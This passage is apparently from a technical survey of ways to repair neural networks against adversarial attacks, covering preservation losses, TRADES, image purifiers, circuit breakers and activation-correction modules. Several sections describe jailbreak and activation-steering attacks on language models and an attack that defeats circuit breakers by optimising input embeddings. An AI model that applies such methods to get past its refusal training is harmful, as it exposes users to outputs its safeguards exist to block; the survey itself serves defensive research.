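Both effects would damage LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. With the original encoder, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 76.2 on clean images and 2.3 under attack across two captioning and two question-answering tasks. With the label-trained encoder it scored 61.6 and 28.3, and with the FARE encoder 71.1 and 33.2. But in another system, OpenFlamingo, the label-trained encoder scored slightly higher than FARE, 13.3 against 11.9, when the attack was twice as strong as the one used in training.

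Logits are the raw scores for each class or token, before the network turns them into probabilities. Matching them carries more information than matching only the winning label, including how close the other options came. Yet changing the two leading logits from (5.0, 4.9) to (4.9, 5.0) reverses the decision, even though the squared distance is only 0.02. In a two-class model, changing the logits from (2, 0) to (5, 3) gives a squared distance of 18 but leaves the probabilities at 88% and 12%. For a language model with 262,144 possible tokens, most of the distance may come from tokens the model would never choose.

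A distance between probability distributions gives little weight to such tokens. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all options. It is zero only when p and q agree, and its value depends on which distribution comes first.

Suppose the reference gives 49% to each of two good replies and 2% to a harmful one. Repair 1 almost drops one good reply, giving 97%, 1% and 2%. Repair 2 keeps both good replies but raises the harmful one, giving 34%, 34% and 32%. The divergences, using natural logarithms, are:

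| | Repair 1, loses a good reply | Repair 2, gains a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| KL(reference‖repaired) | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| KL(repaired‖reference) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

With the reference distribution first, the loss mainly penalizes the repaired model for losing replies the original could give, so Repair 2 has a much lower loss. This order suits a designer who wants to keep the full range of clean replies. With the repaired distribution first, the two repairs have about the same loss, and the penalty for the harmful reply grows without limit as its probability in the reference approaches zero. That is more useful when the main concern is avoiding outputs the clean model would almost never give.

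Training on replies sampled from the original model is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence with the reference as its first argument. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes bias-augmented consistency training, which samples a reply y from the original model on the clean prompt, then trains the model to produce y on the altered prompt. The loss is −log of the probability that the trained model gives to y. Averaged over many samples, this equals KL(reference‖repaired) plus a constant. The compute required grows with the length of the reply, which can be thousands of tokens for models that write out their reasoning.

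*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) used the same order for the preservation loss, with λ = 0.1. Its correction module reads the last hidden state of a frozen model, Gemma 4 E2B, and adds a correction to the logits to fix ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Correct answers on a 60-question exam rose from 7 to 32, while the score on a sample of MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at 125 out of 200. All 60 questions were in the training data, so the exam does not test whether the module corrects new mistakes. A LoRA update reached 50 correct answers, but its MMLU score fell to 64. Both methods left the original weights frozen, so freezing alone cannot explain the difference in MMLU scores.

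Kishore reports that lowering λ to 0.01 reduced the exam score to 21 and left MMLU unchanged. That run also doubled the rank of the module and quadrupled the steps in one stage of training, so it cannot isolate the effect of λ. Kishore also departs from the two-term objective by computing the preservation loss on the same answers that the module is learning to change, so the two parts of the loss conflict on every example.

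Matching hidden states avoids the need for a reply. In the loss that Shah and colleagues use, training adds up

‖h(ℓ, t) on the attacked prompt − h(ℓ, t) of the frozen model on the clean prompt‖²

over every layer ℓ and a chosen set of tokens t. The tokens must correspond, which is a problem because a disguised request may share no words with the plain one. Shah and colleagues therefore compare only the tokens that both prompts have in common at the end, usually about six markers that close the user's turn and open the reply. The model could match the clean activations at those tokens and still draw on altered activations earlier in the prompt while it writes.

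Hidden-state distance also doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses each direction. In the worked example, the perturbations (2, −1) and (1, 2) are equally long, so they add the same amount to the loss, but the first leaves the score unchanged and the second raises it by 5. A module trained on this distance may reduce differences that don't affect the output while leaving small errors in directions that do. Summing the loss over several layers also gives more weight to layers with larger activations. If activations are ten times as long at one layer as at another, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much to the loss there.

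Dividing by length solves the problem of scale, but a loss that uses only the angle has the same fault as TeCoA's, because it leaves the vectors' lengths unconstrained. Matching the vectors by plain distance constrains their angles too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image vector and any text vector changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖/‖φ₀(x)‖.

Experiments with language models have given mixed results on which distance is best. Irpan and colleagues found that output matching defended better against jailbreaks, while Shah and colleagues found that activation matching defended reasoning models better against most adaptive attacks.

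### TRADES and the moving reference

The idea of tying attacked predictions to clean ones is older than these methods. In 2019, the usual form of adversarial training compared the output on an attacked image with the correct label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, compared it with the output on the clean image instead. Their method, TRADES, trains a classifier F by minimising

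loss(F(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ near x of loss(F(x), F(x′))

where y is the correct label and x′ is an attacked version of x. In this formula λ works the other way round, so a smaller value puts more weight on robustness.

The formula follows from splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. In the first, the network misclassifies the input even when it is clean. In the second, it classifies the clean input correctly, but the input lies so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed change pushes it across. The label term reduces the first kind of error, and the matching term reduces the second by moving the boundary away from the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, an easier task,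 robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point.

TRADES takes its reference, the clean prediction F(x), from the network being trained rather than from a frozen original. The reference therefore changes during training, and only the label term keeps it useful. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with inputs on a line whose correct label switches at every step of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As the weight on matching grows, TRADES approaches the constant classifier. With a frozen reference, a constant answer would have a large matching loss, because the original network gives different answers to different inputs.

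*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) contains a version of the objective that is closer to repair. For unlabelled images, a separately trained standard model supplies the target. One loss term compares the new model's clean output with that target, and another compares its attacked output with the same target. The paper uses this two-term objective to train a new classifier, not to repair an existing one. The KL divergence in the loss takes the attacked output as its first argument.

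### Evidence from image purifiers

In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) directly compared several such losses on CIFAR-10 for purifiers, which clean images before classification, as Liao and colleagues' denoisers do. All but one of the losses measure distance in pixels, so the results may not carry over to purely activation-based repair. The attacks also targeted the classifier without the purifier, so the robust accuracies are probably too high.

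| What the purifier learns | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 94.78% | 0% |
| Turn attacked images into clean ones | 89.26% | 85.33% |
| The same, and return clean images unchanged | 94.74% | 82.73% |
| Return clean images unchanged, and give both versions the same purified image | 94.75% | 0.85% |
| Return clean images unchanged, and give both versions the same hidden state | 94.64% | 38.16% |

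In Chen and Lu's comparison, training on clean and attacked images together gave robust accuracy 2.6 points lower than training on attacked images alone, but clean accuracy 5.5 points higher. The average of the two accuracies was also higher, at 88.7% against 87.3%. Chen and Lu conclude that the combined training falls short, but on these figures it gives more correct answers overall unless more than about two thirds of inputs are attacked. The attacked-only result comes from an existing purifier, DISCO, so a difference in architecture may explain some of the gap.

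Chen and Lu's explanation for the lower clean accuracy fits the case for a preservation loss. A purifier trained only on attacked images learns to subtract an attack. Because a clean image looks almost the same as an attacked one, the purifier subtracts a similar pattern from it, even though it contains no attack. When they subtracted attack patterns directly from clean images, a classifier got 89.94% of them right, close to the 89.26% for the purifier trained only on attacked images.

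The two losses modelled on TRADES did much worse. Matching in pixels gave almost the same results as using no purifier, which suggests that the purifier learned to return every image nearly unchanged. Doing so adds almost nothing to the loss on clean images and little on attacked ones, because the attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The loss that used the clean image as the target for both versions allowed the same shortcut, but training avoided it. A fixed target may therefore have helped, although Chen and Lu did not test this separately.

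### Restoring the original's mistakes

A reference taken from the original network needs no labels, so designers can train on any inputs they have. However, a perfect repair also restores the original network's mistakes, which would affect about 5% of images for the classifier in Chen and Lu's experiments.

Training a language model to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain one helps only if the model refuses the plain one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 complied with 57.8% of harmful requests without any attack, and that various attacks raised the rate to as much as 95%. Perfectly restoring the model's clean behaviour would only bring the rate back to 57.8%. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency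 training can worsen misaligned behaviour the model already had.

If correct labels exist for some inputs, the designer can remove or correct the references known to be wrong. This gives up strict preservation on those inputs, which is usually the intention.

### Rerouting instead of matching

Circuit breakers, the method that Zou and colleagues introduced, dispense with a clean target for harmful content. They train a LoRA update so that the model's activations on harmful text point away from where they pointed in the original model. For a harmful example with original activation h₀ and new activation h, the rerouting loss is

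max(0, cos(h, h₀))

It reaches zero as soon as the two vectors are at right angles, and turning further brings no extra reward. For ordinary conversations, the method uses a retain loss, ‖h − h₀‖, which is a preservation loss on hidden states. The total at training step t out of T is

α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

Training begins with almost all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10, so the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 while the weight on the other loss rises from 0 to 5. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

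The harmful examples don't need to contain an attack. Zou and colleagues often remove the request and keep only the harmful reply, because with the request in place the model might refuse and never produce the activations they want to change. The method therefore doesn't depend on predicting how an attacker will phrase the prompt. The retain set includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and for Llama-3 it also includes refusals, so that the model keeps refusing as it normally does.

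Rerouting blocks an attack but does not restore the clean output, because the loss contains no information about that output. In the worked example, attacked P has the activation (2, −1.5). The vectors (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2) are both at right angles to it, so each has a rerouting loss of zero. The first scores 5.5 and gives class A, while the second scores −5.5 and gives class B. In a language model, the rerouted activation typically produces a refusal or incoherent text.

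Rerouting may be enough for requests that the model should never fulfil, and it can improve on the original model. Mistral's compliance with such requests without an attack fell from 57.8% to 4.9%, which restoration could not have achieved. Rerouting does not help when the user needs the clean answer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot defend image classifiers against attacks that change the label, because no label is harmful in itself.

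They also tested a direct attack on activations, which adds vectors to the outputs of ten layers to weaken refusals. Training reduced Llama-3's compliance under this attack from 91.2% to 8.7%. Its scores on general tests hardly changed, but it refused 6.2% of harmless real-world requests, up from 2.2%. The robustness figures may be too favourable, since *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100% attack success rate by changing how the attacker optimises the vectors that stand in for input tokens.

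## Correction modules trained on clean and attacked pairs

The training objective scores a correction, but the module's form and position determine which corrections it can make. The usual form is a residual bottleneck. It takes in the activation h, computes a correction c(h) and passes the sum to the next layer:

C(h) = h + c(h), with c(h) = B·φ(Ah)

The matrix A compresses h to a short inner vector. The function φ applies a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrix B expands the result back to the width of h. The designer trains A and B on pairs of a clean input and an attacked version of it.

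Before training, the designer sets B to zero and fills A with small random numbers. This makes c(h) zero for every h, so the repaired network starts out identical to the original, with a preservation loss of zero. Setting both matrices to zero would also give an identical network, but training could never change it. With ReLU, the gradient for B would stay at zero because φ(Ah) is zero, and the gradient for A would stay at zero because B is zero.

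For a language model with activations of width 4,096, a module with an inner width of 64 has two matrices of 4,096 × 64 entries, or 524,288 parameters in total. Biases would add another 4,160. One such module after each of 32 layers would add 16.8 million parameters, as many as a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. A LoRA update of rank 64 to such a matrix also has 524,288 parameters. The update is linear, so the owner can merge it into the matrix after training, but a bottleneck module must stay separate because it contains a nonlinearity.

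The nonlinearity also lets a bottleneck with an inner width of one solve the earlier two-number example in the same way, by replacing negative values of h₂ with zero. With A = (0, −1) and B = (0, 1), the correction is (0, max(0, −h₂)), which cancels negative values of h₂ and leaves other values unchanged.

A narrow bottleneck limits what the module can undo. Every correction is a combination of the 64 columns of B, so it lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. A perturbation in a random direction has on average 1.6% of its squared length in that subspace, and the module cannot remove the rest. It may not need to, because it can cancel a perturbation's effect on the output while leaving most of the perturbation in place. In the example, the score is h₁ + 2h₂, so adding 3 to h₁ restores the score of the attacked input P just as well as adding 1.5 to h₂.

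### How small input changes grow with depth

Because perturbations can grow from layer to layer, the position of a module matters. Liao and colleagues measured the growth by computing, at each layer ℓ,

E(ℓ) = ‖f(ℓ, x′) − f(ℓ, x)‖ / ‖f(ℓ, x)‖

where f(ℓ, x) is the activation that the clean image x produces at layer ℓ, and x′ is the changed image. They averaged E over 30 attacked images, before and after a denoiser had cleaned them. The denoiser, which they had trained to restore pixels, removed much of the perturbation from the image. By the top layer, the remainder had grown almost as large as the perturbation from the uncleaned attack. It was also much larger there than the perturbation from random noise.

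How much a perturbation grows relative to the clean activation depends on its direction. Suppose each layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and a clean image starts as (0, 8). After three layers it is (0, 1). A perturbation of (0.1, 0) starts at 1.25% of the clean activation's length and grows to (0.8, 0), which is 80%. A perturbation of (0, 0.1) shrinks along with the clean activation and stays at 1.25%. An attacker searches for directions like the first, while random noise is spread over all directions.

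Pixel distance from the clean image is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. In Liao and colleagues' weaker attack, the attacked images were on average 0.0177 from their clean originals. One denoiser reduced this distance to 0.0140 but reached only 20.0% accuracy under the attack, while another doubled it to 0.0359 and reached 51.4%.

### A denoiser guided by deep activations

Liao and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017 with the high-level representation guided denoiser, which cleans the image before it reaches the classifier, Inception v3. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image in stages and then rebuilds it, with links that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Like the bottleneck, it computes a correction and adds it to its input. The loss is the summed absolute difference between the classifier's deep-layer activations on the cleaned image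 and on the clean original. The gradient passes back through the classifier, but training changes only the denoiser.

They compared activations at two depths, the last convolutional layer and the logits, and also tried training on correct labels. The training set had 210,000 attacked images, made by applying seven attacks to each of 30,000 clean ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs. In the middle two columns, the attacker used Inception v3 itself and could change each pixel value by up to 4 or 16 out of 255. In the last column, the attacker used Inception v4, which had played no part in training.

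| What the denoiser learns to match | Clean | Attack of size 4 | Attack of size 16 | Size 16, from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Correct labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

Matching activations instead of pixels raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 13.8% to almost 70% with the same architecture. Training on labels worked best against attacks made with Inception v3, which was also used to make training examples. It did slightly worse than matching logits on clean images and on attacks made with the classifier not used in training, so it may have overfitted to the training attacks.

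The clean accuracy is surprisingly good for a denoiser that never received a clean image as input in training. The purifier that Chen and Lu tested, also trained only on attacked images, lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, while matching logits lowered it by 0.5. The attacks in Liao and colleagues' training set ranged in size from 1 to 16, and the images with the smallest attacks are nearly clean, which may have helped.

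The guided denoiser's output is further from the clean image in pixels than the attacked image was, because the denoiser removes some of the attack but adds a pattern that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. This pattern can also help classifiers that the denoiser wasn't trained with. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy under the stronger attack from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% reached with a denoiser trained with that ResNet. It also worked on 250 kinds of object missing from its training set.

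A version of the method won a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, in which the organisers ran 107 teams' defences against every team's attacks. It scored 0.953, and the runner-up scored 0.924. The winning entry averaged four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of those classifiers had already gone through adversarial training, so the score was not due to the denoisers alone. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the attacks did not account for the denoiser, and the method later failed against attacks that did.

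### Regenerating the most exposed filters

*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2020) uses a module inside the network to correct only the parts of an activation that a universal attack disturbs most. Universal attacks add one fixed pattern to every image. An attacker can compute such a pattern in advance and print it on a sticker.

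Each layer of an image classifier applies many filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image or over the previous layer's output. If r is the change in a filter's input and W its weights, the change in its output satisfies

largest change in output ≤ ‖W‖₁ · largest change in input

where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A filter with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 1 has a norm of 2, so input changes of at most 10 can move its output by at most 20. Borkar and colleagues ranked the filters in each layer by this norm, which requires no data. The ranking matched the disturbance they measured in the first layers of two classifiers. It ignores how later layers respond, however, so a filter with a small norm could still matter if the next layer gives it a large weight.

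They tested whether correcting half of the first layer's filters would be enough by removing the perturbation from the top-ranked half on 1,000 images. Accuracy rose from 10% to 56% on CaffeNet, from 25% to 68% on GoogLeNet and from 25% to 67% on VGG-16. Each network ended two points below its accuracy on clean images. Like activation patching, this test relied on the clean activations.

The trained version uses a feature regeneration unit, a block of four small convolutional layers with a link that carries its input to its output. The unit takes in the vulnerable half of a layer's outputs and corrects them, while the other half passes through unchanged. Borkar and colleagues placed units in at most six layers, froze the rest of the network and trained the units on clean and attacked images together. The loss compares the network's final answer with the correct label, so the regenerated activations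 need not equal the clean ones.

A universal attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-152, the most accurate network tested, from 79% to 27%, and the correction units brought it back to 76.1%. The paper reports clean performance only through restoration accuracy, which is the accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images divided by the accuracy on clean images. ResNet-152 scored 98.2%. If the divisor is the original network's accuracy, as the paper's figures for undefended networks suggest, the repaired ResNet-152 kept its 79% accuracy on clean images, while VGG-16 fell from 68.4% to about 66%.

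When trained on only one kind of universal attack, the units still achieved restoration accuracy between 84% and 98% on six others. Liao and colleagues' denoiser scored 74% on ResNet-152 under the original attack, only seven points above no defence, but it had been trained on attacks made separately for each image. Borkar and colleagues did not test their units on attacks of that kind.

They did let an attacker with full knowledge of the units compute a new universal pattern, after training the units further on such attacks. On CaffeNet this attacker changed 42% of predictions, compared with about 90% without a defence. A universal pattern is easier to defend against than most attacks, because a unit can learn what it looks like.

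### Patches for failures found in use

Sometimes the defender has no attack to train against, only a collection of inputs on which the deployed network failed. Fang and colleagues designed PatchNAS for this case. Once the gate has picked out the faulty stage, a small patch network takes in that stage's input M and adds its result to the stage's output, so the next stage receives

S(M) + K(M)

where S is the original stage and K the patch. If the two outputs differ in shape, one more convolution aligns them. Because the patch works from the stage's input, a perturbation written directly into the stage's output would never reach it.

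Fang and colleagues search for the patch's structure instead of designing it by hand. The patch has two cells, each a small graph whose links can be convolutions, pooling steps or plain copies. They first train one large network that contains every possible patch, using unlabelled images from where the classifier is deployed. The training tasks are predicting how far an image has been rotated, colouring a grey image and solving a jigsaw made from an image. They then draw 200 candidate patches from this network and keep the one with the best average result. They do not compare this patch with a hand-designed one, so it is unclear how much the search contributes.

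Finally, they train the chosen patch on labelled failures and the normal training images that activate the gate. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a patch trained with 100 labelled failures corrected between 34% and 37% of other failures, averaged over 15 kinds of natural noise. The best competing method corrected 31–32%. On a harder set of images with 2,000 labelled failures, the patch corrected 23%. The repair took about ten minutes for most networks, while some competing methods took more than 11 hours. The ten minutes exclude training the probes and the large search network, which the owner can do in advance.

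The gate also limits the patch's effect on clean inputs. For one network, Fang and colleagues trained the patch on 2,847 images, 100 of which were failures. The other 2,747 were clean training images, so the gate opened for about 5.5% of the 50,000 in the training set. The remaining 94.5% kept exactly their original outputs, which a module that processes every input cannot guarantee.

Another way to place a module is to try every position. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained separate modules to undo single image corruptions such as blur, inverted colours or rotation. They froze the shared network and trained each module on pairs of corrupted and clean images, so that its output for a corrupted image was more similar to the activation of that image's clean version than to the activations of other images. To choose a layer,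 they trained a module at every position for five epochs (passes through the data), then fully trained the one with the best validation accuracy. When they used fewer than five epochs, they sometimes picked the wrong layer. Trying every position takes more computation than activation patching, but it measures how well a trained module performs without access to the clean activation.

Their modules could also be applied in sequence to images with several corruptions at once. None of the modules had been trained on such images, but together they were consistently more accurate than a single network trained on all the corruptions. Mason and colleagues chose the modules to match the corruptions they had applied, whereas a defender facing an unknown attack would first have to identify it.

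*Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (2024) deals with deliberate attacks when the defender has few examples and little time. The method leaves the deployed classifier unchanged and adds a transformer already trained for another purpose. It uses a small set of clean and attacked images to train only the transformer's normalisation parameters, which rescale its activations. With so few trainable parameters, the module is less able to memorise the examples.

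### Modules trained together with the backbone

Some plug-in modules look like repairs but train the whole network along with the module. In 2023, Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a module that first separates reliable entries of an activation from unreliable ones. A small network gives each entry a value m between 0 and 1, where 1 means reliable. A second small network, Q, then computes a correction for the unreliable part. The output is

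m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ Q((1 − m) ⊙ h)

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The first two terms add up to h, so this is again h + c(h), with a correction that leaves reliable entries almost untouched.

An extra classifier attached to the module trains it to tell reliable entries from unreliable ones. The classifier must predict the correct label from the reliable part, the most likely wrong label from the unreliable part, and the correct label again once Q has corrected the unreliable part. Earlier modules switched unreliable entries off. Kim and colleagues found that correcting them gave slightly higher robust accuracy, 46.4% compared with 45.8% when the module passed on only the reliable part.

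Those figures are for ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter classifier, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Adversarial training without the module reached 44.1%, so most of the robustness came from training the backbone on attacked images. The module lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 81.5%. Kim and colleagues give an explanation similar to Chen and Lu's, that the module also corrects clean images and loses useful information. With a different form of adversarial training, the module raised clean accuracy slightly.

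Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), introduced by Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, only rescales what is already in the activation. It gives each channel, the output of one filter over the whole image, a mask value close to 0 or 1. Let s₁ be the total magnitude of all channels and s₂ the total for the channels with mask 1. The module computes

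F = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies masked channels by 1 − F and the others by F. If s₁ is 100 and s₂ is 70, F is 0.92, so the masked channels shrink to 8% of their size while the others keep 92%.

In use, the module only shrinks channels, but during training it also runs in reverse, enlarging each channel by the fraction it would otherwise remove. One loss term penalises the network when an attacked image gives a larger error with its channels shrunk than with them enlarged. Another pulls the attacked image's logits towards those of the clean image and away from those produced with enlarged channels. As in TRADES, the clean image's logits change as the network trains.

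Gonçalves and colleagues do not explicitly say whether they freeze the backbone, but their results show that they train it. If the backbone were frozen, switching the module off after training would restore the original network's accuracy, and it does not. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where PGD-20 is an attack that follows the gradient for 20 steps.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Added parameters |
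|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% | none |
| With Kim and colleagues' module | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% | 1.26 million |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% | 0.27 million |
| With A3, then switched off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% | none in use |

Under AutoAttack, 2.4 of A3's 3.0 points of improvement remain when the module is off, so those 2.4 points come from changes to the backbone. The module itself adds 0.6 points under AutoAttack but 7.1 under PGD-20. This gap suggests that the rescaling works partly by making the gradient harder to follow, which hinders a simple attack more than a thorough one. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for this problem and found that more attack steps and larger perturbations lowered accuracy, as they should. Those checks rule out the most obvious cases, but the AutoAttack results are still more reliable than the PGD-20 results.

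A3 changes clean behaviour in a way that clean accuracy does not measure. It lowered the network's average confidence on correctly classified clean images from 84% to 71%. The labels are the same, but a system that acts only on predictions above 80% confidence would act less often.

Adding more modules does not necessarily help when they train along with the backbone. With one A3 module in ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.3% when the module followed the last of the four blocks and 47.0% when it followed the first. With modules after both the third and fourth blocks, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 36.9% and clean accuracy to 71.1%. Borkar and colleagues could use up to six units, but they kept the backbone fixed while training them.

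### Matching the design to access, data and time

An owner who can only process inputs before they reach the network can use an image denoiser. Liao and colleagues' version needs 30,000 unlabelled images for training, and because it transfers between classifiers, the owner can train it using a substitute classifier. It is hard to recommend where attackers can study the defence, because it fails against attackers who know how it works.

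If the hidden layers are accessible but the backbone must stay frozen, the choice of module depends on what is known about the attack. Regeneration units suit a fixed pattern that appears on many inputs. Borkar and colleagues trained theirs on a single GPU, but needed four passes through the labelled ImageNet training set. PatchNAS suits an owner who has a hundred labelled failures and must keep most outputs identical, although the evidence for it covers only natural noise. When attacked examples are scarce, a module can also learn from a model of clean activations.

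For an owner who can retrain everything, A3 is better supported than the frozen designs because it was tested against AutoAttack with full access to the module. It also adds fewer parameters and reduces clean accuracy less than Kim and colleagues' module. But A3 starts from an adversarially trained network that is about 85% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the ordinary classifier in Chen and Lu's tests reached about 95%. Replacing an ordinary network with an A3 network would probably reduce clean accuracy by around ten points, mostly because of adversarial training.

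In none of these studies can the attacker write directly to the activations. A residual bottleneck can help against such an attack, whereas an image denoiser cannot, because the input is already clean. The bottleneck's training pairs are easy to make, since the designer can store clean activations and add perturbations to them without crafting any inputs. The module must come after the last place where the attacker can write, so no position works if the attacker can write to the final layer.

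## Corrections that pull activations back towards clean ones

A correction module trained on attacked examples may work poorly against other kinds of attack. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) trained a text classifier on examples of a word-replacement attack. Between the 20th and the 100th pass through the data, accuracy under that attack rose from 48% to 57%, but accuracy under an attack that alters single characters fell from 42% to 23%. Other repairs are designed to avoid this problem by modelling only clean activations. They move each incoming activation towards the clean ones and don't require information about the kind of attack that changed it.

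### Projection onto the main directions

The simplest model of clean activations is a flat subspace. The designer runs the network on clean inputs, collects the activations at one layer and subtracts their mean μ. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the p directions along which the activations vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the projection is P = VVᵀ, and the repair replaces h with

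μ + P(h − μ)

A perturbation d has a part Pd inside the subspace and a part (I − P)d at right angles to it. The projection removes (I − P)d and leaves Pd unchanged.

Suppose clean activations always have two equal entries, (t, t), and average to zero across inputs. The upper part of the network computes the score 3h₁ − 2h₂ and outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The clean activation (1, 1) scores 1, so the output is A. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.3) changes it to (0.7, 1.3), which scores −0.5, so the output becomes B. Projection replaces both entries with their average and returns exactly (1, 1).

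An attacker who knows about the projection can add (−1.1, −1.1) instead. The result, (−0.1, −0.1), is a possible clean activation, so the projection doesn't change it and the output is B. But with the projection, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1.41 to reach the boundary between the classes, about five times the 0.28 needed without it.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, prove a more general result for linear classifiers with a randomly chosen boundary. If the clean data lie in an r-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, the distance to the boundary in the whole space is on average at most √(r/n) of the distance within the subspace. For 64 dimensions out of 4,096, the average ratio is at most one eighth. Training does not choose boundaries at random, so the gain in distance may differ for a real network.

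With a small p, the projection removes most perturbations but also discards detail from clean activations. If the leading p components hold 90% of the clean variance, for example, the projection discards the other 10%. A larger p preserves more of this detail but also leaves more of the perturbation in place.

An attacker who can write to activations could replace a dog's activation with one from a clean picture of an ostrich. The projection would leave the replacement in place because it is a genuine clean activation. The projection may also preserve much of the usual steering vector, which is a difference between average clean activations and so lies in the space they span. Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations match no prompt, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since a vector can lie in the subspace without equalling any clean activation.

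### Self-healing by closed-loop control

Real activations probably lie on a curved surface, and an error left uncorrected at one layer affects all later layers. Chen and colleagues handle both problems with closed-loop control, which measures a system's state and adjusts it while the system runs. They took the idea from chip design, where sensors on a finished chip detect manufacturing faults and a control circuit compensates for them.

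Their method adds a control vector u to the activation at each layer, so that layer t receives x + u instead of x. Each layer has an embedding function E that maps any activation to a nearby point on the surface of clean activations. In practice, E is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, then reconstructs it. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with the error in the classifier's output, and all the training data are clean.

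For each input, the method looks for the controls that minimise the total over all layers of

½ · (distance from x + u to the clean surface)² + (c/2) · ‖u‖²

The second term penalises large controls. Standard control problems also penalise missing the final target, which here would be the correct label. The label is unknown when the network is in use, so Chen and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

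If the surface is flat and there is only one layer, the best control is

u = −(I − P)(x − μ) / (1 + c)

It leaves a fraction α = c/(1 + c) of the part outside the subspace. With c = 1 half of that part remains, and with c = 0.001, the value used in the experiments, about 0.1% remains. If every layer preserves lengths and angles, an input perturbation z leaves a squared error after t layers of

α²ᵗ‖(I − P)z‖² + ‖Pz‖²

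With c = 1, three layers reduce the part of the perturbation outside the subspace to an eighth of its length, while the part inside keeps its length. Real layers also stretch some directions, so the general bound multiplies the error by the most they can stretch it. For curved surfaces and nonlinear layers, the bound also includes a term that grows with the square of the perturbation's size.

A control at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so the method can't simply solve each layer separately. It finds the controls in four steps:

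1. It sets each layer's control to E(x) − x, which moves the activation to its reconstruction.
2. It runs the network forwards with these controls and stores the activations.
3. It works backwards from the last layer. At each layer it computes how a change there would affect the costs at later layers, then takes ten gradient steps on that layer's control.
4. It repeats the forward and backward passes, three times in the experiments.

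Taking several steps at each layer before moving to the next reduces the number of full passes. Every prediction still needs several forward and backward passes through the network, whereas a feed-forward module needs only one forward pass.

Chen and colleagues trained one set of embedding functions and used it on five networks of different sizes. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The attacker knew about the controls only in the last row. The PCA rows use flat subspaces instead of autoencoders.

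| Backbone and correction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correction | 94.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, PCA | 87.0% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary training, autoencoders | 92.8% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial training, no correction | 82.4% | 48.7% |
| Adversarial training, PCA | 81.0% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training, autoencoders | 87.5% | 66.6% |
| Adversarial training, autoencoders, attacker knows the controls | 82.3% | 48.8% |

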